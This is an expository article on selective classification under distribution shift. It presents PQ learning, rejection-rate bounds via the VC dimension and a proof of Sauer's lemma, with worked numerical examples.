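# Selective classification under distribution shift: bounding rejection rates with the VC dimension and Sauer's lemma

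## Selective classifiers, two distributions and the VC dimension

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns a label to each point of some space X. The points may be lung scans, messages or plain numbers, and the labels here are always 0 or 1. A learning algorithm picks the classifier using training points whose labels are known. A selective classifier can also decline to label a point. Selective classification under distribution shift covers cases where the points to label come from a different source than the training points did. Withholding labels reduces errors, but a classifier that withholds too many is useless even on points from the training source. Researchers therefore try to bound how often those points go unlabelled. Their main tools, the VC dimension and Sauer's lemma, belong to the statistical learning theory that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began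 in the late 1960s.

A selective classifier, written h|S, is a pair consisting of a classifier h and a set S of points that it will label. If x is in S, the selective classifier outputs h(x). Otherwise it outputs nothing, and we say that it rejects x or abstains on x. Rejection indicates only that a label for x would be unreliable.

Selective classification is older than learning theory. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem, and one of his criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, brought abstention into computational learning theory. Their learner outputs a program that can answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know", and they called the learner reliable if the program never gives a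 wrong "Yes" or "No". As they pointed out, a program that always answers "I don't know" meets this condition, so they also required that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program abstain on at most a fraction ε of points from the distribution that supplied the training data. Both papers assume that the distribution does not change.

### Two distributions and two rates

The training points come from a distribution P and the test points from a distribution Q. We study the setting of *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), in which Q can be any distribution. In one of the paper's examples, a system trained to find abnormalities in lung scans from before 2019 receives scans of COVID-19 patients. In another, spammers keep altering pictures to evade a filter for explicit images. They paste large coloured rectangles over images, for example, and methods that defend only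 against imperceptible changes do not cover such alterations.

The true labelling function, f, stays fixed. An image has the same correct label in training and testing, and only how often it appears may change (statisticians call this covariate shift). If a legislature redefined which images are illegal between training and testing, f would change, and none of the guarantees would apply.

Two numbers measure performance. The rejection rate on P is the probability that a fresh point from P falls outside S:

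rej_P(S) = Pr[x ∉ S], with x drawn from P.

The selective error on Q is the probability that a point from Q is both accepted and mislabelled:

err_Q(h|S) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x) and x ∈ S], with x drawn from Q.

Because of the "and" in the second formula, the selective error is a share of all test points, including those that get no label. Suppose S contains only 20% of Q, and h is wrong on half of that part. The selective error is then 0.10, although half of the labels that the classifier gives are wrong. A small selective error is therefore a weaker guarantee than high accuracy on the test points that get a label. Some authors use risk and coverage instead, where coverage is the share of points that receive a label. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) sets out these terms, in which a perfect selective classifier has zero risk and the highest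 coverage compatible with it.

The learner must assume something about f, because if f could be any function, the labels on training points would carry no information about other points. The standard assumption, called the realizable setting, is that f belongs to a class C of classifiers that the learner knows in advance, such as all intervals on a line or all half-planes. The learner's basic operation is then empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, which takes a list of labelled points and finds a classifier in C that makes the fewest errors on the list. Since f is in C and makes no errors on the training data, ERM returns a classifier h that fits every training label, though h may differ from f. Theorists usually treat ERM as a black box and ask how many calls to it an algorithm needs, which separates the statistical question from the computational one.

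The realizable assumption also narrows the reasons for rejecting a point. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises when a point's features do not determine its label, or when the true function lies outside the learner's class, and more training data resolves neither. Novelty means that the test point is too unlike the training points. When f is deterministic and lies in C, neither source of ambiguity exists, and the only remaining reason to reject a test point is that the training points may not determine f there.

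### Why abstention and unlabelled test points are both necessary

Let P put all its weight on a single point x₀. The learner then sees only one label, f(x₀), however many training points it receives. Let Q put all its weight on another point x₁, and suppose C contains two classifiers that agree on x₀ and differ on x₁. A learner that must label x₁ can only guess, and for one of the two possible f's it guesses wrong with probability at least 1/2. Since every test point is x₁, a wrong guess makes it wrong on all of them. A learner that may abstain can set S = {x₀} and reject x₁, so its rejection rate on P and its selective error on Q are both zero. Goldwasser and colleagues use this one-point P to show that no classifier without the option to reject can guarantee few errors on arbitrary test points.

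Abstention is still not enough if the learner has to fix S before it sees any test points. Even if h has an error rate of only 1% on P, an adversary can look for a point x in S that h mislabels and submit a test set of n copies of x, so that all n labels are wrong. High average quality of h or S doesn't prevent this, because the adversary needs only one accepted mistake. This can also happen without an adversary. Scans from patients with a new disease may each look normal and lie close together, and if h is wrong on one of them, it is probably wrong on most.

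A learner that ignores the test points can avoid this problem only by choosing an S on which h makes no mistakes. This is reliability in Rivest and Sloan's sense. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Kivinen showed in 1990 that learning under this requirement can take exponentially many examples, even for rectangles with uniformly distributed points and P = Q. A learner that sees the unlabelled test points first can see that one odd scan appears a thousand times and reject that part of the space.

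### Learning an interval

Intervals on the real line are the simplest class for which we can follow both halves of the argument by hand. The true function f labels x as 1 if x lies in an unknown interval [a, b] and 0 otherwise. The distributions P and Q are arbitrary.

Suppose first that the training data contain some positive points, say negatives at 1, 2, 9 and 11 and positives at 4, 5 and 6. Every interval that fits these labels contains [4, 6] and lies inside (2, 9). So a test point in [4, 6] is certainly positive, and one outside (2, 9) is certainly negative. Only the gaps (2, 4) and (6, 9) are undecided. If the learner rejects points in these gaps and labels everything else, it makes no test errors for any Q. An adversary then has no accepted mistake to repeat, so the learner does not need the test points in this case.

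A symmetry argument shows that the classifier is unlikely to reject a point from P. Suppose we add one fresh point from P to the n training points. It falls in the left-hand gap only if it is the smallest positive among the n + 1 points or the largest negative to the left of a. There are two corresponding positions for the right-hand gap. All n + 1 points are drawn independently from P, so each is equally likely to occupy any given position, and the fresh point occupies one of these four with probability at most 4/(n + 1). With 399 training points, this bound is 1%.

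The result is different when every training point is negative, as would naturally happen with a detector of illegal images that its designers had to train without any illegal images. Any interval that contains no training point then fits the data. Every other point lies inside some such interval, so a learner that tolerates no errors must reject everything except the training points. If P is continuous, the learner therefore rejects every fresh point from P with probability 1.

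Goldwasser and colleagues get round this by tolerating a few errors and looking at where the test points fall. The training points cut the line into regions. The learner rejects every region that contains more than k test points, for some chosen number k, and labels everything else 0. The true interval contains no training point, so it lies entirely inside one region. The learner makes no errors if it rejects that region, and at most k if it accepts it, because an accepted region holds at most k test points. With 1,000 test points and k = 10, the error rate on the test set is at most 1%, wherever the test points came from. If an adversary includes more than k copies of a single positive point, the learner rejects the region containing them, so none of the copies causes an error.

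### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues turned these requirements into a definition. A learner L receives n training points from P with their labels, and n points from Q without labels. It outputs a selective classifier h|S. For given ε, δ and n, the learner (ε, δ, n)-PQ-learns the class C if, for all distributions P and Q and every f in C,

Pr[rej_P(S) + err_Q(h|S) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of both samples. L PQ-learns C, without further qualification, if it runs in polynomial time and there is a polynomial p such that the condition holds for every ε and δ above zero as soon as n ≥ p(1/ε, 1/δ).

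Neither extreme strategy meets the condition. Rejecting everything gives zero selective error but a rejection rate of 1, while accepting everything gives a rejection rate of zero but a selective error that can be high, depending on Q. When P = Q, the condition requires the classifier to reject or mislabel at most a fraction ε of points, so it labels at least 1 − ε of them correctly, which is the ordinary standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

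The definition adds the errors on Q to the rejections on P. It leaves out rejections on Q, even though the user wants those points labelled, because no learner can guarantee that few of them will be rejected. Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and Q uniform on [5, 6], and let f be an interval that begins inside [0, 1] and ends somewhere beyond 1. The training labels are consistent with an interval that ends at 1.1, 5.5 or 20. The learner may well be right to reject all of Q, and the definition should not penalise it for doing so. A high rejection rate on P, where the learner has labelled data, means that it is discarding points it had the means to label. How far a low rejection rate on P limits the rate on Q depends on how much the two distributions overlap. A user can estimate either rate from held-out points without knowing any labels.

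In the published reviews of *Beyond Perturbations*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, two referees had reservations about this trade-off. One pointed out that the classifier may abstain on a large part of Q, and asked whether some assumptions on Q could improve this. The other doubted that the unlabelled data would exist, since the developer would have to know that P was unrepresentative, collect points from Q, and then not label them. This second objection is strong for a company building a face classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues agree that such a company should gather a more diverse training set or drop the project, because rejections that fall mostly on one group of people are themselves harmful. The objection is weaker where labelling test points is forbidden, as when a messaging platform can label public messages but its staff may not read private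 ones. It is also weaker where test points arrive in batches anyway. An image filter, for example, can run again each night over the day's uploads, and the images it rejects then can still be inspected.

The definition can be extended to cover accuracy on P by giving the learner unlabelled points from an equal mixture of P and Q and requiring a total of ε/2 instead of ε. The error on the mixture is the average of the errors on P and Q, so err_P + err_Q is at most ε, and the rejection rate on P is at most ε/2. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies this to imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions, and the test environment may differ from the training environment. At each of H time steps, a separate PQ learner gets the expert's labelled states from the training environment and unlabelled states from an equal mixture of the two environments. If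 each learner has a rejection rate of at most γ, the chance of meeting a rejected state during an expert run of H steps in the training environment is at most Hγ. So γ has to shrink like 1/H, and since the number of examples grows like 1/γ², the number of recorded runs grows like H².

### The transductive setting

In PQ learning, Q may depend on f, P and the learner's algorithm, but not on the particular training sample. A determined adversary would look at the trained classifier before choosing the test points, and the transductive setting allows for that. In this setting, the learner receives the whole unlabelled test set before it chooses S, and its errors are counted on that set rather than on future points from Q.

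The learner first picks h from the labelled training sample. An honest test sample z of n fresh points is then drawn from P. An adversary who knows the training sample, z, f, h and the learner's code replaces any number of points in z with arbitrary points, producing the submitted test set x̃. The learner sees x̃ but not z, and chooses S. The score is the fraction of x̃ that h|S accepts and mislabels, plus the fraction of z that falls outside S.

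For example, let n = 1,000, and let the adversary replace 100 honest points with copies of one point that h mislabels. Suppose the learner chooses an S that excludes those copies and 12 of the 900 untouched points, and that one of the 100 discarded originals, which the learner never saw, also lies outside S. No errors remain, and the rejection rate on the honest sample z is 13 in 1,000. Rejecting the 100 copies does not add to this rate. The 12 untouched points that the learner rejected are false rejections, and in general the share of false rejections never exceeds the rejection rate on z.

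The referee who doubted the supply of unlabelled data also objected that a realistic adversary would know S and pick its points from inside it, starting an arms race. The order of moves answers much of this objection, because the learner chooses S last and the adversary has no fixed S to aim at. If the algorithm is deterministic, the adversary can work out which S would follow from each possible test set, but the guarantees that Goldwasser and colleagues prove in this setting hold for all test sets at once, including the one the adversary would prefer.

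### Counting labellings

The bounds on rejection depend on how varied a class of classifiers is, measured by the number of ways it can label a list of points. Each classifier labels a list of m points with a string of m zeros and ones. Two classifiers that differ elsewhere can give the same string, so even an infinite class produces at most 2^m labellings. A class shatters the m points if it produces all 2^m labellings. The VC dimension of the class, written d, is the size of the largest set of points that it shatters. The growth function gives, for each m, the largest number of labellings that the class produces on any m points.

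A threshold classifier labels a point on the line 1 if it is at or above some number t, and 0 otherwise. As t increases, the labelling of three points x₁ < x₂ < x₃ changes from 111 to 011 to 001 to 000, and no other labelling is possible. A single point can receive either label, but two points can't be labelled 10, because any threshold that labels the smaller point 1 also labels the larger one 1. Thresholds therefore shatter one point but no set of two, so their VC dimension d is 1.

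Intervals have a larger VC dimension, d = 2. They produce all four labellings of two points, because an interval can cover both points, either one, or neither. On three points x₁ < x₂ < x₃, they produce seven of the eight labellings. The missing one is 101, which would need an interval that contains x₁ and x₃ but not x₂. Any three points on a line have a middle one, so intervals can't shatter a set of three.

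| Points m | All 0/1 strings | Thresholds (m + 1) | Intervals (m(m + 1)/2 + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 56 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 1,001 | 500,501 |

The last row shows why a finite VC dimension is useful. By Sauer's lemma, once a class fails to shatter sets of some size, its growth function stops doubling and grows only as a polynomial of degree d. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to d. The rule that labels x by the sign of sin(θx) has one parameter, as a threshold does, but its VC dimension is infinite because it can shatter sets of any size with suitable choices of θ.

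### Choosing S after seeing the data

These counts apply to rejection as well as to labelling, because a set S is a 0/1 rule, with 1 for "reject" and 0 for "accept". The learners described so far are designed to reject no training point. What does that imply about how often they reject fresh points from the same distribution?

If S were fixed before the training sample was drawn and rejected none of its 1,000 points, its rejection rate on P would almost certainly be low. If S rejected more than 1% of P, the chance that 1,000 independent training points would all avoid the rejected part would be less than 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

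But the learner chooses S after seeing the training sample, so the calculation no longer applies. In the worst case, S is the set of training points. It then rejects none of them, but under a continuous P it rejects a fresh point with probability 1. The family of all finite sets shatters every finite set of points, so having no rejections in the sample is no evidence of a low rejection rate on fresh points.

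The region rule for intervals with all-negative training data lies between these cases. With 1,000 training points there are 1,001 regions. With 1,000 test points and k = 10, at most 90 regions can hold more than ten test points each, so the learner rejects at most 90. If 90 regions were picked by their position in the order before the sample was drawn, they would contain about 9% of P on average. An adversary who can see the training points will instead fill the 90 regions with the most probability under P, which contain about 31% on average for any continuous P.¹ Raising k to 100 cuts the number of rejected regions to nine and their expected share to about 5%, but allows 10% errors. In all these cases the learner rejects no training point. The rejection rate on fresh points depends on how many different sets S the learner could have ended up with. Measuring this requires counting rejection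 patterns, the 0/1 records of which points in a list each possible S rejects.

¹ With N regions, the j largest have an expected total share of (j/N)(1 + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/N).

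## Why a rule that rejects no training point rejects few fresh ones

We write each rejection rule as a 0/1 function g that equals 0 on S and 1 elsewhere. The family G contains every rule the learner could choose, and we fix G before drawing any data. The learner may then use everything it has seen, including the test points, to choose a rule from G.

The region rule for intervals fits this description. In the earlier example, it rejects at most 90 gaps between training points whatever the data are, so G can be the family of all unions of at most 90 intervals. We can also describe in advance the family of sets that Rejectron, the learning algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, can reject.

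### Counting rules

If a single rule rejects more than a fraction ε of P, the chance that n independent points from P all escape rejection is below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). If G has N members, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most N times as large, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), use the same count for classifiers that make no training errors. It gives a sufficient sample size of

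n ≥ (1/ε) ln(N/δ).

With that many points, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every rule in G that rejects no training point has a rejection rate of at most ε on P. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, 300 points are enough for one rule and 1,682 are enough for a million rules.

This count is useless for an infinite family such as the unions of intervals, and for a finite family it can overstate how many training points are needed. Suppose each point consists of k yes/no features, and a rule rejects a point if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. There are at least 2^(k(k−1)/2) such rules, a figure that Blumer and colleagues take from the literature on threshold logic. With k = 1,000, the formula above requires about 35 million training points to guarantee a rejection rate of at most 1%. The VC dimension of the family is at most 1,001, and the bound we derive from it below requires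 only about 2.8 million.

Counting rejection patterns instead of rules gives a smaller bound. Two rules that reject exactly the same points in a list are indistinguishable on that list, so we can count them as one. We write Π_G(m) for the growth function of G, which here counts rejection patterns on m points.

### Sauer's lemma

If G has VC dimension d, then for every m,

Π_G(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d).

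Vapnik and Chervonenkis published this result in 1971, in a paper on when sample frequencies converge to probabilities. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published it independently in 1972. Sauer was studying the combinatorics of set systems, and Shelah was working in model theory, a branch of logic. Shelah credited Micha Perles, so some authors name the lemma after Sauer, Shelah and Perles.

The shortest proof uses a stronger statement that Alain Pajor published in 1985. Fix m points, and describe each rejection pattern by the set of points it rejects. Let F be the family of these sets, each listed once. F shatters a set A if every subset of A is the intersection of A with some member of F. Pajor's statement is that F shatters at least as many sets as it has members.

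We prove the statement by induction on the number of members of F. If F has one member, it shatters the empty set, so the statement holds. Now let F have two or more members, and suppose the statement holds for all smaller families. Some point x lies in at least one member of F and outside at least one other. Let F₁ be the family of members that contain x, and F₀ the family of members that don't. Both are smaller than F, so F₁ shatters at least |F₁| sets and F₀ shatters at least |F₀| sets.

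None of these shattered sets includes x, because all members of F₁ include x and all members of F₀ omit it. F shatters every set that F₁ or F₀ shatters. If F₁ and F₀ both shatter a set A, we count A twice, but F then also shatters A ∪ {x}, because members of F₁ give the subsets that include x and members of F₀ give those that omit it. We have not yet counted A ∪ {x}, since it includes x, so it makes up for the double count. F therefore shatters at least |F₁| + |F₀| = |F| sets, which completes the proof.

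Sauer's lemma follows. If G has VC dimension d, then F shatters no set of more than d points. The m points have C(m,0) + … + C(m,d) subsets with at most d points, so F has at most that many members.

For thresholds, d = 1 and the sum is 1 + m. For intervals, d = 2 and the sum is 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 = m(m + 1)/2 + 1. Both match the direct counts in the earlier table. On three points, for example, intervals produce seven patterns and shatter seven sets (the empty set, the three single points and the three pairs). No bound that uses only d and m can improve on the lemma, because the family of all sets with at most d points has VC dimension d and attains the sum.

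For m ≥ d ≥ 1, the sum is at most (em/d)^d, a simpler expression that is often easier to use, where e is about 2.718. Multiplying each term C(m,i) by (m/d)^(d−i), which is at least 1, does not decrease the sum. The result is (m/d)^d times the sum of C(m,i)(d/m)^i for i from 0 to d. By the binomial theorem, the sum in this product is at most (1 + d/m)^m, which is at most e^d.

Many papers use the shorter bound m^d, including Goldwasser and colleagues, who bound the number of labellings of 2n points by (2n)^d. For thresholds, where d = 1, this is one too small, since m points have m + 1 labellings. Blumer and colleagues state that m^d + 1 is always large enough, and that m^d is large enough if d and m are both at least 2. The error makes no practical difference. For thresholds on 20,000 points, it changes the base-2 logarithm of the count, which the bounds use, by less than 0.0001.

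When d = 10 and m = 20,000, there are 2^20,000 strings of m zeros and ones. Sauer's sum allows about 2^121 of them, (em/d)^d allows about 2^124, and m^d allows about 2^143.

### The random-split lemma

Let x be the training sample of n points, and let z be n further points, all independent draws from P. In the transductive setting, z is the honest test sample. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

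Pr[some g in G rejects no point of x and at least εn points of z] ≤ Π_G(2n) · 2^(−εn).

We first draw 2n points from P and split them at random into two halves of n points, x and z. Since the 2n points are independent and identically distributed, x and z have the same joint distribution as if we had drawn them separately. We can therefore hold the 2n points fixed and study only the randomness of the split.

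If a rule rejects s of the 2n points, the first of them lands in z with probability 1/2. If it does, n − 1 of the remaining 2n − 1 places are in z, so the second lands there with probability (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is less than 1/2. The probability keeps falling with each rejected point that lands in z, so all s land there with probability at most 2^(−s). For example, if the rule rejects three of ten points, the exact probability is 1/2 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12, and the bound is 1/8.

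A rule that rejects s < εn of the 2n points cannot reject εn points of z, however the split falls. If s ≥ εn, the probability that the rule rejects no point of x is at most 2^(−εn). For a given split, whether a rule fails depends only on which of the 2n points it rejects. There are at most Π_G(2n) such rejection patterns, so by the union bound, the probability that some rule fails is at most Π_G(2n) · 2^(−εn). This bound is the same for every choice of the 2n points, so it also holds when we draw them at random.

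The proof counts patterns on 2n points so that we have a finite list of patterns before the split decides which points are training points. We can then add up the failure probabilities for the patterns on the list. Patterns on the n training points alone would not be enough, because all the rules we worry about have the same pattern there, a string of n zeros, which carries no information about fresh points. We also couldn't count patterns on the whole of X, since there may be infinitely many.

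If we set the bound equal to δ and solve for ε, we get

ε = [log₂ Π_G(2n) + log₂(1/δ)] / n.

So each doubling of the number of patterns allows one more rejection among the n fresh points. Let d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The shorthand (2n)^d gives about 2^143 patterns, which allow 143 rejections, and log₂(1/δ) adds 4.3. With probability at least 95%, every rule in G that rejects none of the 10,000 training points rejects at most 147 of 10,000 fresh points, or about 1.5%. Using Sauer's sum instead of the shorthand lowers this limit to 125 points. Lowering δ from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20,000 raises the limit by only about ten points.

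The statement covers all rules in G at once, so it doesn't matter how the learner chooses one. The transductive adversary knows z and can try to steer the learner towards a rule that does badly on it, but if the 95% event has occurred, no rule in G that accepts all of x does worse on z than the bound allows. This is why Goldwasser and colleagues prefer a guarantee on z to one on P.

The region rule rejects a union of at most 90 intervals. Blumer and colleagues show that unions of up to s intervals have VC dimension 2s, so the VC dimension here is 180. With 1,000 training points, Sauer's sum, which is exact for this family, gives about 2^868 patterns on 2,000 points. The lemma's bound is then 872 rejections among 1,000 fresh points, or 87%, far above the average of about 31% that we found for the 90 most probable gaps. With 10,000 training points and the same limit of 90 rejected regions,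 the bound drops to 14.8% and the average to about 5.1%.

Some of this slack comes from the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of failures as if no two of them happened together. For example, with 1,000 training points and 1,000 fresh ones, a rule that rejects every point at or above some number t can accept every training point and reject k fresh ones only if the k largest of the 2,000 points are all fresh. The probability of this is at most 2^(−k), so with probability at least 95%, no such rule that accepts every training point rejects more than four fresh ones. The lemma multiplies 2^(−k) by the 2,001 patterns, which raises the limit to fifteen fresh points at the same confidence level.

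### The rejection rate on P itself

PQ learning requires a bound on the true rejection rate on P, but there may be no second sample. Blumer and colleagues, following Vapnik and Chervonenkis, introduce a second sample only for the proof.

We call a training sample x bad if some rule in G rejects none of its points but has a rejection rate on P above ε. For each bad x, we choose one such rule and then draw n more points z from P. The chosen rule depends only on x, so z is independent of it, and the expected number of points of z that it rejects is more than εn. If n is at least 2/ε, the rule rejects at least εn/2 of these points with probability greater than 1/2. For n ≥ 8/ε this follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random count falls far below its mean. Blumer and colleagues check the remaining values of n directly.

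It follows that at least half of the probability of drawing a bad x passes to the event that some rule rejects no point of x and at least εn/2 points of z. The random-split lemma, with ε/2 in place of ε, bounds the probability of that event. We obtain

Pr[x is bad] ≤ 2 Π_G(2n) · 2^(−εn/2).

For n below 2/ε the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the inequality holds trivially. Solving for ε gives

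ε = (2/n) [log₂ Π_G(2n) + log₂(2/δ)].

In the example with d = 10 and n = 10,000, the rejection rate on P is at most 2.5% with Sauer's sum and 3.0% with the shorthand. These bounds are about twice those for a fresh sample because the proof goes through an imaginary sample.

Blumer and colleagues study classification errors, so their counterpart of the rejected region is the set of points where a classifier h differs from the true function. They show that comparing every classifier with one fixed function leaves the growth function unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues instead treat a rejection rule as a classifier whose true function is the constant 0, so each rejection counts as an error. The bound on rejections is therefore the standard theorem that a classifier without training errors has a low error rate, applied to the class of rejection rules.

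Blumer and colleagues also show that a sample size n is sufficient if it is at least both (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). This formula is easy to use but gives a larger sample than necessary. For d = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, it gives about 82,800 points, while solving the inequality numerically with Sauer's sum gives about 28,300.

The argument assumes that the set of bad samples has a well-defined probability, and some unusual families of rules can violate this. Blumer and colleagues give an example that relies on the continuum hypothesis. They order the numbers from 0 to 1 so that each has only countably many predecessors, and each rule rejects everything from some place in this order onwards. The family has VC dimension 1. Yet for any finite training sample, one of its rules accepts the sample and rejects every number after the sample's last point in the order. That rule accepts only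 countably many numbers, so its rejection rate under the uniform distribution is 1. Intervals, rectangles and half-spaces satisfy the assumption, and Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the issue by letting X be finite or countable.

### Rules that reject some training points

A learner cannot always accept the whole training sample, particularly when some training labels are wrong. The random split still works if we compare the two rejection rates instead of requiring one of them to be zero. For any α > 0, Goldwasser and colleagues show that

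Pr[some g in G has rate on z ≥ (1 + α) × (rate on x) + ε] ≤ Π_G(2n) · exp(−2αεn/(2 + α)²).

Suppose a rule rejects s of the 2n points, A of them in x and B in z. The rule fails if B ≥ (1 + α)A + εn. Since B = s − A, this means A ≤ (s − εn)/(2 + α), whereas a random split puts s/2 of the rejected points in x on average. A Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of random 0/1 values falls a given fraction below its mean, shows that a shortfall this large has probability at most exp(−(αs + 2εn)²/(4(2 + α)²s)). Since (αs − 2εn)² is never negative, (αs + 2εn)² is at least 8αsεn. Substituting this cancels s in the exponent and gives the stated bound for each pattern. The union bound over patterns then multiplies it by Π_G(2n).

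With α = 1, d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Sauer's sum gives ε = 3.9%. A rule that rejects 1% of the training points then rejects at most 2% + 3.9% = 5.9% of the fresh ones. Choosing α = 0.1 to get closer to the training rate would raise ε to about 19%.

For the true rate on P, Blumer and colleagues quote an inequality due to Vapnik that avoids a choice of α. Let p be the rejection rate of a rule on P, let p̂ be the share of training points that it rejects, and let L = ln Π_G(2n) + ln(8/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in G satisfies

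p − p̂ ≤ 2√(pL/n).

Statisticians call this a relative-deviation bound, because the permitted gap shrinks with p. To obtain a bound on p from it, note that the inequality implies √p ≤ √p̂ + 2√(L/n). Substituting this for √p on the right-hand side gives

p ≤ p̂ + 2√(p̂L/n) + 4L/n.

The analysis of Rejectron under label noise rests on a version of this inequality.

### Why the rate is near d/n

By Sauer's lemma, L is at most about d ln n when δ is not extremely small. If a rule rejects no training point, only the term 4L/n remains, so the bound is of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. If p̂ stays fixed at, say, 20% while n grows, the middle term is larger than 4L/n, and the gap between p and p̂ is of order √(d/n), again up to a logarithmic factor.

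Suppose that a single rule rejects 1% of P. Among 10,000 training points we expect 100 rejections, with a standard deviation of about 10, and the probability of no rejections is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. If the rule instead rejects 51% of P, we expect 5,100 rejections, with a standard deviation of about 50, and the probability of 5,000 or fewer is about 2%. A sample rate at least one percentage point too low is therefore almost impossible in the first case but much more likely in the second, because the count varies less when the rejection rate is near zero than when it is near one half.

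A rule with rejection rate ε rejects none of n sample points with probability about e^(−εn), whereas a rule with rate 1/2 + ε has a sample rate of 1/2 with probability of order e^(−2ε²n). The union bound needs these probabilities to be smaller than one over the number of patterns, or roughly n^(−d). The first is that small once ε is about (d ln n)/n, and the second only once ε is about √((d ln n)/n). Halving ε therefore takes a little over twice as many points when the rule accepts the whole sample, but a little over four times as many when estimating rates near one half. Blumer and colleagues compare the two sample sizes for half-spaces and note that the larger one gives an accurate estimate of the error of every half-space, even when none of them fits the data.

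No bound that holds for all families can be smaller than order d/n. Let P give probability 1/n to each of d rare points and the rest to one common point, and let G contain, for every subset of the rare points, a rule that rejects exactly that subset. Each rare point is missing from the training sample with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 0.37. The rule that rejects exactly the missing points rejects no training point, and its expected rejection rate on P is about 0.37d/n. For d = 10 and n = 10,000 this is 0.037%, far below the upper bound of 2.5%.

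Devroye and Lugosi (1995) quote an older, corresponding theorem for learning, due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis and to Haussler and others. It covers problems in which some classifier in the class makes no errors. Whatever the learning rule, its expected error on the worst such problem is at least (d − 1)/(2en) × (1 − 1/n). The 2 in the denominator is there because a learner that guesses the labels of unseen rare points gets half of them right on average. In *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues also include the failure probability δ and show that a learner needs on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + d/ε examples. The known upper bound for learners that fit all their training labels differs only by a factor of ln(1/ε) on the second term.

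That logarithm is unnecessary for some families, including the threshold rules above, but not for all. Geometers have constructed families of VC dimension d for which hitting every member of probability ε takes on the order of (d/ε) ln(1/ε) points, even when the points are chosen optimally, so a random training sample needs at least that many.

### Comparison with a held-out sample

A developer with a finished selective classifier can check its rejection rate much more simply by drawing m new points from P and counting how many it rejects. If S was final before anyone looked at these points, they are independent of S, and the calculation for a single rule applies. If all m points are in S, the rejection rate on P is at most ln(1/δ)/m with confidence 1 − δ, which is 0.03% for m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If 12 of 1,000 points are outside S, the exact binomial calculation with the same δ gives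 an upper limit of about 1.9%. Neither calculation involves the VC dimension or any other property of G, so both work even for a neural network whose VC dimension is very large or unknown.

The table compares this check with the bounds from counting patterns, for d = 10 and δ = 0.05, using Sauer's sum.

| What we observe | Upper bound on | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
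| No rejections among n training points | Rate on n fresh points | 9.2% | 1.25% | 0.16% |
| No rejections among n training points | Rate on P | 18.6% | 2.5% | 0.32% |
| 1% rejections among n training points | Rate on P | 32.5% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| No rejections among n held-out points | Rate on P | 0.30% | 0.03% | 0.003% |

The held-out bound is 60 to 100 times smaller than the training-sample bound on P for the same observation. The check needs no labels, so the extra points may also be easy to obtain, and a developer who has them should use them for this check.

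The check cannot predict the rejection rate before the learner has run. It certifies one particular S, and if the rate turns out to be 30%, the developer learns only that this S is unsuitable. The pattern count applies to every P and every choice from G, so it can show in advance that a given algorithm will have a low rejection rate with enough data. Proofs that an algorithm PQ-learns a class need this guarantee.

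Reusing the held-out sample also needs care. Suppose that an image filter computes a new S each night for a year. If the held-out points stay secret and nobody changes the filter in response to the results, a union bound over the 365 rules is enough. With 10,000 held-out points and no rejections on any night, all 365 rejection rates are below 0.09% with 95% confidence. But if the developer adjusts the filter whenever it rejects too many held-out points, later choices of S depend on those points, which have become part of the training data.

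An adversary who has seen the points causes the same dependence. The transductive adversary, for example, could put many copies of a test point into each gap that contains unusually many points of z. The region rule would then reject those gaps, and its rejection rate on z would be well above its rate on P. So z cannot serve as a held-out sample, although the random-split lemma still applies to it. A developer who wants the sharper held-out bound has to draw new points after fixing S, or keep some the adversary has never seen.

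## Rejecting every point on which consistent classifiers disagree

The training labels rarely single out one member of C. The members that agree with every training label form the version space, V. In the realizable setting, f belongs to V because it makes no training errors. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies a selective classifier that labels a point only if every member of V gives it the same label. Here h is any member of V, and S is the set of points on which all members of V agree. The rejected points, on which at least two members of V differ, form the disagreement region of V, written DIS(V). *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* equivalently describes DIS(V) as the set of single points that V shatters.

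This classifier never makes an error. If x is in S, then h and f give x the same label, since both belong to V. El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that P = Q, but this argument does not use the distribution of x, so it holds for every Q, and even when an adversary picks the test points after seeing S. The classifier also accepts every training point, because all classifiers in V agree on those points. The learner therefore needs no test points, and it remains only to determine how often it rejects fresh points from P.

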